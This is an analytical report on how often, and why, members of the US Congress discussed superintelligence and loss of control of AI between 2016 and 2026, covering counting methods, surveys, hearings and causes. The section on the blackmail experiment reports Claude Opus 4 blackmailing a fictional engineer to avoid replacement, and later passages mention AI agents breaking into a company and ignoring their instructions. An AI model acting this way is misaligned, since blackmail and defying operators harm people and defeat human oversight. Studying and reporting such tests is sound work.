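Congress discusses AI far more than it did in 2016, and several organisations have measured the increase. But most of them counted every mention of AI, so a bill about AI in farming adds as much to the total as a bill about superintelligence. A limited search found no published count of how often "superintelligence", "AGI" or "loss of control" comes up in hearings or the Congressional Record. The closest substitutes are an industry group's study of the 2023 hearings and an amateur survey in which language models scored members of Congress.

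### Attention to AI of any kind

The longest-running figures come from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the data service Bloomberg Government searched for AI keywords in documents from the 2019–2020 Congress. It found them in 173 bills, 70 committee reports and 243 reports by the Congressional Research Service. The total of 486 was more than three times that of the previous Congress.

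Congress's research staff wrote half of those documents, so the documents are only indirect evidence of what members cared about. The method also gave a long defence bill with one paragraph on AI the same weight as a bill entirely about AI.

For the same edition, the consulting firm McKinsey searched the Congressional Record for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". It counted each event once, however often either phrase came up. It did not search for "AI", so the count leaves out events where speakers used only the abbreviation.

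According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, committee reports contained 136 mentions of AI in 2023 and 2024, up 83.8 percent on the previous two years. That implies about 74 mentions in 2021 and 2022. If a mention means one report, as in the 2021 edition, the figures for the three Congresses from 2019 to 2024 were 70, 74 and 136. On that reading, interest was almost flat before ChatGPT and nearly doubled afterwards, though the two editions may have used different keywords.

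Members also proposed more bills. Stanford HAI counted 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times the number in 2022. Only four passed both chambers in 2024, so the count is better evidence of members' interest than of what Congress was willing to pass.

The newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, replaces the count of mentions with a count of witnesses at hearings on AI. There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Researchers searched hearing titles and descriptions for words such as "algorithm" and "automation", then checked by hand that AI was the main subject. They found 107 hearings and 425 witness appearances.

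The twentyfold rise that Stanford HAI reports since 2017 starts from five witnesses, about as many as appear at one hearing, so almost any later figure looks large by comparison. The series also begins five weeks after Ted Cruz's 2016 hearing on AI, and including that hearing would have nearly doubled the starting figure. The sevenfold jump from 2022 to 2023 is more informative because it coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT.

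There were 22 percent fewer witnesses in 2025 than in 2023. But in 2025 the House held its hearing on two races with China, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill defining loss of control. Attention to AI and attention to extreme risk can therefore move in different directions, so counting one is not a reliable way to measure the other.

The witness count has other gaps. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses by twelve hearing subjects, the largest being general AI governance (113 witnesses) and national security (74), but has no category for catastrophic risk or loss of control. The count covers only hearings, so it omits the experts at the Senate's closed forums in 2023, including the one on "doomsday scenarios". The appendix gives an end date of 30 January 2025, which cannot be right because the series includes 102 witnesses in 2025. The intended date is probably January 2026,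 which is still before the Hugging Face break-in.

Comparing one edition with another can also mislead. The 2025 edition counted 27 AI-related federal laws from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition counted 25 over a period one year longer. The count fell because Stanford HAI replaced its keyword search with a system in which language models find and classify legislation and people then check the results.

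Checking by hand makes a large difference. An anonymous website called *Hearings* lists congressional meetings with AI in the title or committee name. Its entries for May 2026 include hearings on partnerships between banks and financial technology firms and on adding judges to the Supreme Court, because the subcommittees holding them have "Artificial Intelligence" in their names.

### What the parties talked about in 2023

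The technology industry group Chamber of Progress used an AI model to sort testimony from 28 hearings by topic (*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, 2023). If the average of four witnesses per hearing applied in 2023, there were about 33 AI hearings that year, so the group probably covered most of them.

Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness. Democrats were more likely to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour. Ruth Whittaker, who wrote the study, said that over the year lawmakers moved from playing deepfake audio and discussing a new federal agency to "examining specific harms and their remedies". She said Congress was moving towards separate rules for different sectors, with stricter rules where the risks were greater.

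Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress, although the group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. The group's conclusion suited companies such as IBM that preferred rules for particular uses of AI to a licensing agency. The announcement also gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how far apart the parties were.

The change in agenda is still plausible, because neither chamber's main report in 2024 recommended a licensing agency. But part of the apparent change may come from which meetings were counted. The Senate's main discussion of catastrophe in 2023 took place behind closed doors, so a study of public hearings could have recorded a decline in the subject when the discussion had only moved to private meetings. The average topic can also change without any member changing their opinion, for example if the Judiciary Committee holds a hearing on licensing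 in May and a health committee holds one on medical software in November.

### A survey of every member

A survey published online in 2026 tried to measure the views of members of Congress directly. Its author spent a few hundred dollars using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's statements on AI. The author then used a second model, GPT-4o, to score members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China, and compared the scores with a standard measure of political ideology. The author warned that the results were subjective and noisy.

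Roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress, about 3.7 percent, took AGI seriously. The first model found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, or 28 percent. Excluding them raises the share who took AGI seriously to about 5 percent. Those 151 members may have had no opinion, or may have expressed one in a committee room or a local interview that the model did not find.

The survey found no clear party divide on AGI. It listed 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The author described 14 of them as at least somewhat concerned about safety, though only tentatively in one case. Ten of those 14 were Democrats or Sanders. The other seven members on the list worried mainly about losing to China, and six of them were Republicans.

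The existential-risk scores for Congress as a whole looked mostly random when the author plotted them against ideology, but a majority of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. That group is so small that a few different scores could change the pattern. The finding on China is more reliable. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to care only about competition with China, which is consistent with what Chamber of Progress found in the hearings two years earlier using a different method.

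#### Errors in the scoring

Some members are on the list because of weak evidence. The evidence quoted for Eric Burlison of Missouri is a remark that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting AGI. Dan Crenshaw of Texas was included because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Jill Tokuda was included because of very few statements, mainly the question she ran out of time to ask in June 2025.

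The list also leaves out Ritchie Torres, although he spoke at the same hearing as Tokuda about the advantages of reaching superintelligence first. The author observed that three of the members most concerned about safety, Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, had technical backgrounds or were studying machine learning, but the list omits Jay Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI.

Each stage of the process can add errors. The second model cannot score a speech that the first one missed, and if the first misquotes a member, the second scores the misquotation. The author checked many quotations and found few that were made up, but only spot-checked the scores. The scales were also hard to apply. On the China scale, a member scored 50 if competition was one reason for their views on AI and 100 if it was the only reason, so a member whose only remark about AI was about China could get the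 highest score.

False positives are especially damaging because the belief is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of the 384 members who had said something substantial really took AGI seriously. A model that picked out 80 percent of them would find 12. If it also wrongly picked out 3 percent of the other 369, it would add 11 more. The list would have 23 names, about as many as the real one, and almost half would be wrong.

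The survey is better evidence that the group was small than of exactly who belonged to it. Even if the group were twice as large as the survey found, more than 90% of members would have shown no public sign of taking AGI seriously.

The survey is also out of date. Its latest dated statement is from July 2025, when Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was still working on his AGI Safety Act. The survey therefore leaves out what members said after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September. It does not list Greg Casar, Anna Paulina Luna, Ruben Gallego or Eli Crane, who all spoke up in 2026. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, more than the survey had found in both chambers. But joining a caucus commits a member to very little, and this one's name appeals to people who mainly want innovation.

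### Why counting words is not enough

Searching transcripts for relevant words could badly overstate how much members discussed AGI, as the House hearing of June 2018 shows. Its stated subject included general intelligence, so "general intelligence" and "AGI" appear throughout the record. A keyword count would probably rank it among the hearings most concerned with AGI in the period, yet most members asked about something else.

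Searching for more alarming words would not solve the problem, because at the same hearing Fei-Fei Li used "doomsday scenario" to describe a lack of diversity among AI developers.

Several of the search terms have other meanings in Congress. In tax law, AGI stands for adjusted gross income, so a search of the Congressional Record for "AGI" would find many remarks about tax credits. "Loss of control" is a standard term for a type of aircraft accident. "Superintelligence" was a fairly reliable search term until September 2026, when President Trump began to promote "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. If members of Congress adopt his usage, remarks about ordinary chatbots will raise the count.

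A search can also miss the most relevant remarks. John Kennedy's 2023 question about people using AI "to kill all of us" contained none of these terms.

### How a better measure would work

A researcher would first need to allow for the growing number of hearings. The table below uses invented numbers for two years and assumes 33,000 words per transcript, which is close to the real average.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
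|---|---|---|
| AI hearings | 10 | 40 |
| Words in the transcripts | 330,000 | 1,320,000 |
| Mentions of superintelligence | 66 | 132 |
| Mentions per 10,000 words | 2 | 1 |
| Hearings with at least one mention | 5 (50 percent) | 10 (25 percent) |
| Mentions by members, not witnesses | 6 (9 percent) | 66 (50 percent) |

Superintelligence became a smaller part of the conversation about AI in Congress. Mentions of it doubled, but there were four times as many hearings, so the rate per 10,000 words fell by half.

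One witness who specialises in superintelligence can use the word fifty times in an afternoon and raise the rate of mentions for the whole year. Counting the share of hearings with at least one mention guards against this. If that share grows, the subject has spread beyond the specialists. Counting how many different members raise the subject helps for the same reason, since Brad Sherman alone could have produced a small but steady number of mentions from 2003 onwards.

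Members' own mentions of superintelligence, in the last row of the table, rose from 6 to 66, or from about 0.2 to 0.5 per 10,000 words. Their rate almost tripled even though the overall rate fell, because witnesses were mentioning it less often. A researcher who wanted to know what Congress thought would care most about the members' rate, and should leave out witnesses' written statements. It would also help to record who raised the subject, since members sometimes only respond to a witness, as Mazie Hirono did when she discussed AGI in May 2023.

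Finally, somebody has to read the passages and record each speaker's attitude, because a word count doesn't capture it. Blumenthal feared superhuman AI, Torres wanted the United States to build it first, and Tim Sheehy mentioned Skynet to say that he was now less afraid of it. A simple scheme could sort remarks as worried, dismissive, eager or neutral.

Two people should label the remarks separately and report how often they agree, adjusted for chance. If each labeled nine remarks in ten as neutral, they would agree 82 percent of the time even if they assigned the labels at random, so 90 percent agreement would be less impressive than it sounds. The same check would show whether a language model could reliably label a larger set of remarks.

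Nobody appears to have counted how many members took up the subject themselves over the whole period. Missing and late transcripts would make such a count difficult, especially for 2026. A few of the best-documented hearings give a rough idea of the share. In June 2018, two of the twelve members who questioned the witnesses asked about general AI or catastrophe (17 percent). In May 2023, two of the thirteen senators who spoke mentioned a threat to everyone's life (15 percent). In May 2025, none of the 22 senators pressed Altman and the other executives on whether people could keep control of AI. Seven weeks later, four of fourteen House members talked about machines acting beyond their operators' control (29 percent).

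These hearings are too few to establish a trend. The criteria differ slightly between them, and the witnesses in June 2025 had encouraged the discussion. Still, the figures show no steady rise between 2018 and 2025 in the share of members who raised extreme risk when they had the chance. The measured growth up to 2025 was mostly in how often Congress discussed AI at all.

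## Explanations from events and political incentives

Talk in Congress of extreme risk from AI rose in the spring and summer of 2023, fell back in 2024, returned in June 2025 and surged in September 2026. A good explanation has to account for those dates and for the differences between members. Richard Blumenthal went from talking about job losses to talking about human extinction within ten weeks in 2023. Josh Hawley, who sat beside him at the same hearings, did not put loss of control into a bill until 2025, and most members never took up the subject.

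A cause that was as strong in 2024 as in 2023, such as distrust of technology companies, cannot explain the rise and fall by itself. Something that reached every member at once, such as a new chatbot, cannot explain why one senator changed and another did not. Either could still have contributed alongside other causes.

### New models

Hawley gave the simplest explanation at the start of Sam Altman's hearing on 16 May 2023. He said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, official transcript, 2024).

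The dates support him, at least for AI in general. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and committees in both chambers held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023. That was six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the first wave of interest must have been a response to ChatGPT. The number of witnesses at AI hearings rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2023.

But Hawley was talking about publicity more than capability. Since 2020, OpenAI had offered developers GPT-3, an earlier model built with the same basic technique, and Congress had taken little notice. Greg Brockman's 2018 testimony about the growth in computing power had made little impression either. Members reacted once they could type a question and read the answer. At Altman's hearing, Alex Padilla pointed out that AI was not new and that people's phones already used it to correct spelling and suggest replies. He thought the new tools had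 "felt very tangible for the public" because of how people used them.

Legislators in other countries also began to talk more about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that speeches on AI grew from 1.06 percent of substantive debate in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. The broad increase suggests a common cause, and new AI products are the obvious candidate. But over the same period, the share of AI debate connected to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent, so legislators can evidently respond to better models by talking more about AI without discussing loss of control.

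This explanation does not easily fit 2024, when models kept improving but Congress gave AGI little attention. In September OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering and did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Yet that year the Senate's roadmap gave AGI one paragraph, and the House task force gave it no chapter. Blumenthal's subcommittee also moved away from the subject for a time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of its six hearings on AI oversight, lists three on regulation, then one on the future of journalism and one on election deepfakes. The sixth, with former industry insiders, returned to AGI. It was an election year, and senators had an immediate reason to worry about fake videos of candidates.

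A defender of this explanation could reply that members respond to novelty. A first conversation with a chatbot is surprising, but few people outside the field notice a higher score on a mathematics test. This reply is plausible and fits what Hawley and Padilla said, but it makes the explanation much weaker because it means that steady progress in AI had no steady effect on Congress.

Members were slow to notice AI agents, too. In May 2023 Gary Marcus told Mazie Hirono that Auto-GPT, an early agent program, frightened him. She spent the rest of her time on how a licensing scheme might work. Blumenthal later asked how soon it would be practical to build AI that was self-aware or could teach itself. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, but that much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in twenty. Agents became far more capable over the next three years, and most members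 paid attention only after a large group of agents had broken into a real company.

### Warnings from researchers

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) dates the letter to 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, and Fortune described it as a response to that model. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

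The extinction statement came two weeks after Altman's hearing, so it cannot have influenced what senators asked him. Altman signed the statement, although he had not mentioned extinction to the senators.

The date of a warning can show only that it might have influenced someone, so a member citing the warning is better evidence. Near the end of Altman's hearing, Hawley cited the pause letter, saying that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that it had about 27,000 signatures and covered only systems like GPT-5. Hawley took a proposal to ask about from the letter, but it did not change what he feared, as loss of control was not among the harms he had just listed.

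At the same hearing, Blumenthal quoted a warning Altman had published in 2015 about the threat superhuman machine intelligence posed to humanity's survival. The warning had been public for eight years, but senators had no particular reason to ask Altman about it until his company became famous.

Hinton influenced Don Beyer more directly. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which collects public statements by officials and experts, includes one from Beyer. As long as "really thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, Beyer said, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". He was relying on an expert's judgment, which is sensible for a legislator on a technical question, but other members could defer to Yann LeCun, who was just as eminent and much less worried.

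Beyer had some technical knowledge, as did Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement. The warnings may have worked best on members who already followed the field, which would help explain why so few changed their minds.

Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, does not fit that description, and he is the clearest case of a member whose concerns changed during the months of the warnings. But by the time he spoke of extinction on 25 July, he had also read the written testimony of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, so the public statements may have added little to what his own witnesses told him.

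His colleagues were less affected. Thirteen senators attended the May hearing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Principles for Regulation* (2023), the official record of the July hearing, lists five as present. Many senators were travelling that day, but they evidently did not consider the subject urgent enough to return early, though the extinction statement had been published eight weeks before.

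Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 and used the attention to repeat his warnings that AI could get out of control. Two months later, the House task force published its 89 recommendations.

Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute, who study the social effects of AI, responded to the pause letter by calling for a focus on concrete, short-term harms instead. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) describe this dispute in *Setting the AI Agenda* and examine how the debate developed in Sweden. They searched newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI, 31 by academics and 14 by politicians. From 2022, writers put more emphasis on short-term risks.

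Swedes had heard the other side. Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears as an expert in the national media. Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. Their sample is small and consists of opinion pieces, which may not reflect what politicians say in parliament. But the case suggests that scientists can publicise a danger for years without many politicians taking it up.

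### The blackmail experiment and the Hugging Face break-in

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a safety test. Testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values.

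The setting was highly artificial. The testers had told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and had left it little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When it had more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as writing to senior staff to plead its case. The 84 percent figure is the rate of blackmail in a situation designed to provoke it, not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

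Neal Dunn asked about the experiment a month later, at the House hearing of 25 June. The experiment suited a hearing because everyone understands blackmail. A member could describe the result in a sentence and see why it might matter without a technical background. It was also hard to dismiss as a critic's invention, because the company had reported it about its own product. Dunn asked only about Claude, but that same week Transformer mentioned a broader Anthropic study in which models from all the major companies resorted to deception, blackmail or corporate espionage in some experimental settings.

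The experiment did not cause the hearing, which the committee had called to discuss China. It may have had more influence on the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced three months later, which included a definition of scheming. But Blumenthal had been talking since July 2023 about machines that resist being turned off, so the test result would have confirmed a fear he already had.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a more plausible cause. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Hawley later held a hearing about it. But the largest burst of proposals came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reported that Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask about the break-in. That was about two months after the break-in and one day after Coxon resigned.

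One reason for the delay is that the House was away until 14 September, so fewer members were in Washington to react to the break-in when it was news. By September they were reacting to both events at once, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Members had heard similar warnings before, but they probably took Coxon's more seriously because they had just seen agents ignore their instructions.

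### Public opinion

Before ChatGPT, public interest in AI seems to have influenced how much members of Congress talked about it, but not how much they talked about its dangers. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages containing the hashtag #AI with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, about social and ethical implications, and about competition between countries.

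Schiff then tested whether busy weeks for the public were also busy weeks for Congress, after allowing for the tendency of each to follow its own recent trend. When public messages rose by one standard deviation (a fairly large weekly increase), members of Congress sent 1.49 more messages than their usual 6.66, an increase of about 22 percent. The results differed by subject:

| Subject of the messages | Change in Congress's messages when the public's rose | Probability of a result at least this large by chance |
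|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4 percent | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2 percent | 0.015 |
| Social and ethical implications | 13.1 percent | 0.149 |
| Competition between countries | 3.7 percent | 0.733 |

Researchers usually treat a result as more than chance only if the probability in the last column is below 0.05. By that standard, the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The influence seemed to run mostly from the public to Congress, since a similar increase in Congress's messages went with a rise of only 2.4 percent in the public's. Schiff found much the same pattern with a second method, which looked for delayed effects and included New York Times coverage.

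The share of members' messages on AI that discussed ethics still rose from almost zero to about half within three years, while the share of the public's stayed below a tenth. If Twitter is a fair guide to what the public wanted, something other than public demand must have led members to raise the subject.

Schiff's study is a reason to doubt that voters pushed Congress to discuss loss of control of AI, but the evidence is limited. People who post with an #AI hashtag are unlikely to be typical voters, and a news story could have prompted both the public and Congress to post in the same week. Schiff's ethics category covered bias, transparency and human rights as well as safety, so it did not measure fear of losing control. The study also ends three years before ChatGPT was released.

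Polls taken since then show that many Americans worry about AI. In the week before Altman's 2023 hearing, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,415 American adults online. Sixty-one percent said that AI posed risks to humanity, and 22 percent disagreed. Risks to humanity could include unemployment as well as extinction, so the poll does not show that most Americans feared losing control of AI.

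The Pew Research Center has several times asked a milder question: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 38 percent were more concerned. By August 2023, 52 percent were. Both surveys sampled about 11,000 adults. The share then stayed about the same, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, in surveys of about 5,000 adults each.

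The 14-point jump closely matches the first rise in congressional interest. But public concern remained high in 2024, when Congress narrowed its agenda, and did not increase again before the June 2025 hearing. The hearings and their press coverage may themselves have contributed to the public's concern in 2023.

People can also tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI but vote based on other issues, such as food prices. The November 2026 exit poll is one of the few signs that AI affected votes, and it is ambiguous. For most of the period, members of Congress who ignored loss of control had little reason to fear losing an election over it.

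### Rivalry with China

Competition with other countries was already a growing theme in Congress before ChatGPT. Schiff found that it appeared in almost none of members' messages on AI in 2017 but in about a quarter by the end of 2019. He could detect no influence from the public, so members, or the experts they listened to, seem to have adopted the theme by themselves.

Competition with China gave members of Congress a respectable reason to discuss AGI. A member who feared ridicule for talking about killer robots could ask what would happen if China built a superintelligence first. This helps explain why the subject returned in June 2025 in the House committee on China. The committee's leaders, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill the same week to ban the federal government from using Chinese AI models.

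In 2023 some senators thought the rivalry with China made regulation more necessary. Lindsey Graham, who wanted a licensing agency, told Altman that no international body would get the rules right without dealing with "the China part of it". He also asked whether a drone could select its own target. Altman said it was possible, but that people shouldn't allow it. Chris Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their systems, and wanted AI that strengthened democracy. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, said there had been many classified briefings on the threats.

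More often, members used the rivalry as an argument against slowing down, as Cory Booker did in 2023 and Speaker Mike Johnson and Joni Ernst did in 2026. They assumed that China would carry on regardless, but the public evidence on that is mixed. Wasil and Durgin found that a Chinese standards committee had told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. They also quoted scientists at Peking University who wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default. In 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

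Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are in China. A government can also sign a declaration and keep building advanced AI. But the statements show that some influential people in China share the concern. Members of Congress seldom mentioned this when they predicted that Beijing would never accept limits.

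Rivalry with China does not explain the timing of Congress's talk about loss of control. The rivalry was strong throughout 2024, when Congress discussed the subject less. The Senate hearing of May 2025 and the House hearing that June were both about winning the AI race, yet only at the House hearing did several members raise loss of control. The rivalry explains much better why most members did not go further, because it let them take AGI seriously and still conclude that the United States should build it as fast as possible.

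### Regret over social media

Blumenthal's subcommittee belongs to the Judiciary Committee, which had spent years on the harm that social media did to children. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said at Altman's hearing that the committee had unanimously approved four bills on the subject the week before, after the problem had gone almost two decades without attention. Senators had this recent experience in mind when they turned to AI.

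Senators connected AI to concerns they already had. Padilla recalled that social media companies had spent too little moderating content in languages other than English, and asked whether AI companies would do the same. Jon Ossoff warned Altman to "get way ahead" on children's safety, or senators would judge his product very harshly. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and wanted a permanent commission to deal with both social media and AI.

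By July, Blumenthal was using the same regret to argue for action on much larger dangers. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, he says that the mistake with social media was "to delay and disregard the danger". That is a reason to act early on any danger, from minor chatbot errors to extinction, but it does not help anyone decide which danger is real.

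Regret over social media also helps to explain why two committees discussed AI differently in June 2023. Senators on the Judiciary Committee were discussing licences and lawsuits, while the leaders of the House Science Committee, which pays for research and had no such history with social media, talked mostly about helping American AI to succeed.

But the regret over social media predated ChatGPT and outlasted the first wave of concern. Blumenthal said he had called for abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier. If regret were enough to produce legislation, Congress would have regulated social media by 2023. Coons complained that it had "demonstrably failed" to do so, and had also failed to pass a data privacy law, even though the industry was asking for one. The obstacles that stopped those bills remained when the subject changed to AI.

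### Distrust of technology companies

Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Booker, a liberal Democrat, share few views, but both distrust large technology companies. In his opening statement in May 2023, Hawley said he wanted AI to serve Americans' liberty, not "the power of the few". Booker told Altman it was "really terrifying" how few companies controlled so much of people's lives. He pointed out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and that Google backed Anthropic while also building its own models. Altman thought having only a few leading developers had advantages, because the government would have fewer to watch.

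This distrust made it easier for the two parties to work together, but it did not lead members to focus on loss of control. Hawley's list of harms that day began with jobs, and he cited IBM's possible plan to replace 7,800 positions with AI. Bengio and Russell testified about loss of control at the July hearing, but Hawley's office emphasised other matters afterwards. Its *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that he asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chain security and the offshoring of jobs.

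Two years later he sponsored a bill that defined loss of control, and by September 2026 he was investigating rogue agents. His distrust of the companies had not changed, so something else must have drawn his attention to the new danger. But the distrust probably made him more willing to believe the danger was real, because if he thought a company had lied about protecting children, he had little reason to trust its word that it could switch off its AI.

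Sanders similarly seems to have moved from worrying about the power of the rich to worrying about superintelligence. Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed the ban on state AI laws partly because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Populists in both parties were unusually willing to slow the industry down, while many of their colleagues wanted its investment and feared losing to China.

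Members can also have the same suspicion about the people giving the warnings. After Coxon resigned, some of the industry's allies claimed the alarm was a campaign to help Democrats propose strict regulation. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who ran a group supporting the president's AI policy, called it "naked political activism".

Democrats did have something to gain, since they were in the minority and an election was two months away. Lieu and Bill Foster had just met Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, to discuss a select committee on AI if the party won. But both men had taken up AI years earlier, when neither had an obvious electoral reason to do so. The election may explain why their party's leaders were willing to listen in September 2026, but it cannot explain why Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican and an ally of the president, asked for a special session of Congress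 the same week.

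## Explanations from witnesses, companies and advocacy groups

Few members of Congress can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control. They rely on witnesses, executives, campaigners and their own staff, any of whom may have a stake in the answer. Some critics think AI companies encouraged talk of catastrophe because it was good for business. Others attribute the talk to a network of donors and advocacy groups who believe the danger is real and have spent heavily to persuade policymakers in Washington of it.

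### What witnesses told Blumenthal's subcommittee

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach examined about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements of one to six lines into themes and looked for ideas about AI that many speakers shared and that might serve the industry's interests.

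Leach found that industry witnesses often said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are advancing the country's values by building it. She also found that senators took up these ideas, the last of which she calls AI nationalism.

Leach argues that senators dropped witnesses' caveats when they repeated claims about AI's benefits. Altman told them in May 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that OpenAI's systems could not yet do so. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Her other example is weaker, because Dick Durbin still spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it. Senators also dropped caveats from warnings, as Blumenthal did when he told Bengio, Russell and Amodei that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away.

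It is harder to show that senators learned these ideas from the industry. Leach quotes William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke in May 2023, four months before Dally testified. Chris Coons also raised his worry about AI that spreads Chinese values at the May hearing, and members of Congress had been posting about competition with other countries since before 2020. Academics could be as enthusiastic as executives. Stuart Russell told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

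Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her numbers conflict. She gives a total of 21 witnesses but elsewhere writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen". Her appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them (38 percent) simply as industry. Including five more with a mixed or former connection would raise the share to 62 percent, but those five include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise it. None of the 21 represented a trade union or a civil rights group.

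Leach's study is only modest evidence against the theory that companies promoted fear. Human extinction is not among her three ideas, although Blumenthal and Helen Toner both spoke of it at these hearings. This suggests that the industry's usual message to senators was reassuring, since a study of executives' common themes should have picked up fear if they had come mainly to spread it. But Leach was looking for ideas based on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, so she could have left out a frequent warning that did not fit. She also gives examples of each theme instead of counting how often it came up.

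Leach does show how believing that AI development is inevitable can weaken a warning about it. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be close, yet he said a pause was not going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach's conclusion that he would not consider limiting the companies' power is too harsh, since he was preparing a plan to license them at the time.

### The case that companies promote fear

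A company that warns its product could threaten humanity is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers may hear only that claim. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that they commonly acknowledged risks to introduce proposals for more technology. A company can argue, for example, that AI is dangerous and that careful people like its own staff should therefore build it first. However, the executives differed widely, and the texts were not testimony to Congress.

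According to the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, the institute's Sarah West said executives were encouraging the belief that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand. She thought this benefited the industry, because the belief moves responsibility from elected officials to the companies they are supposed to oversee. West also thought senators' friendly treatment of Altman in 2023 showed how well his private dinner with lawmakers had worked.

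Other critics worried about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential dangers would distract members from biased systems, misinformation and weak privacy protection. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. Both spoke to Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

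Like Gary Marcus, Raji feared that licences would shut out smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That would be 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that takes in $50 million.

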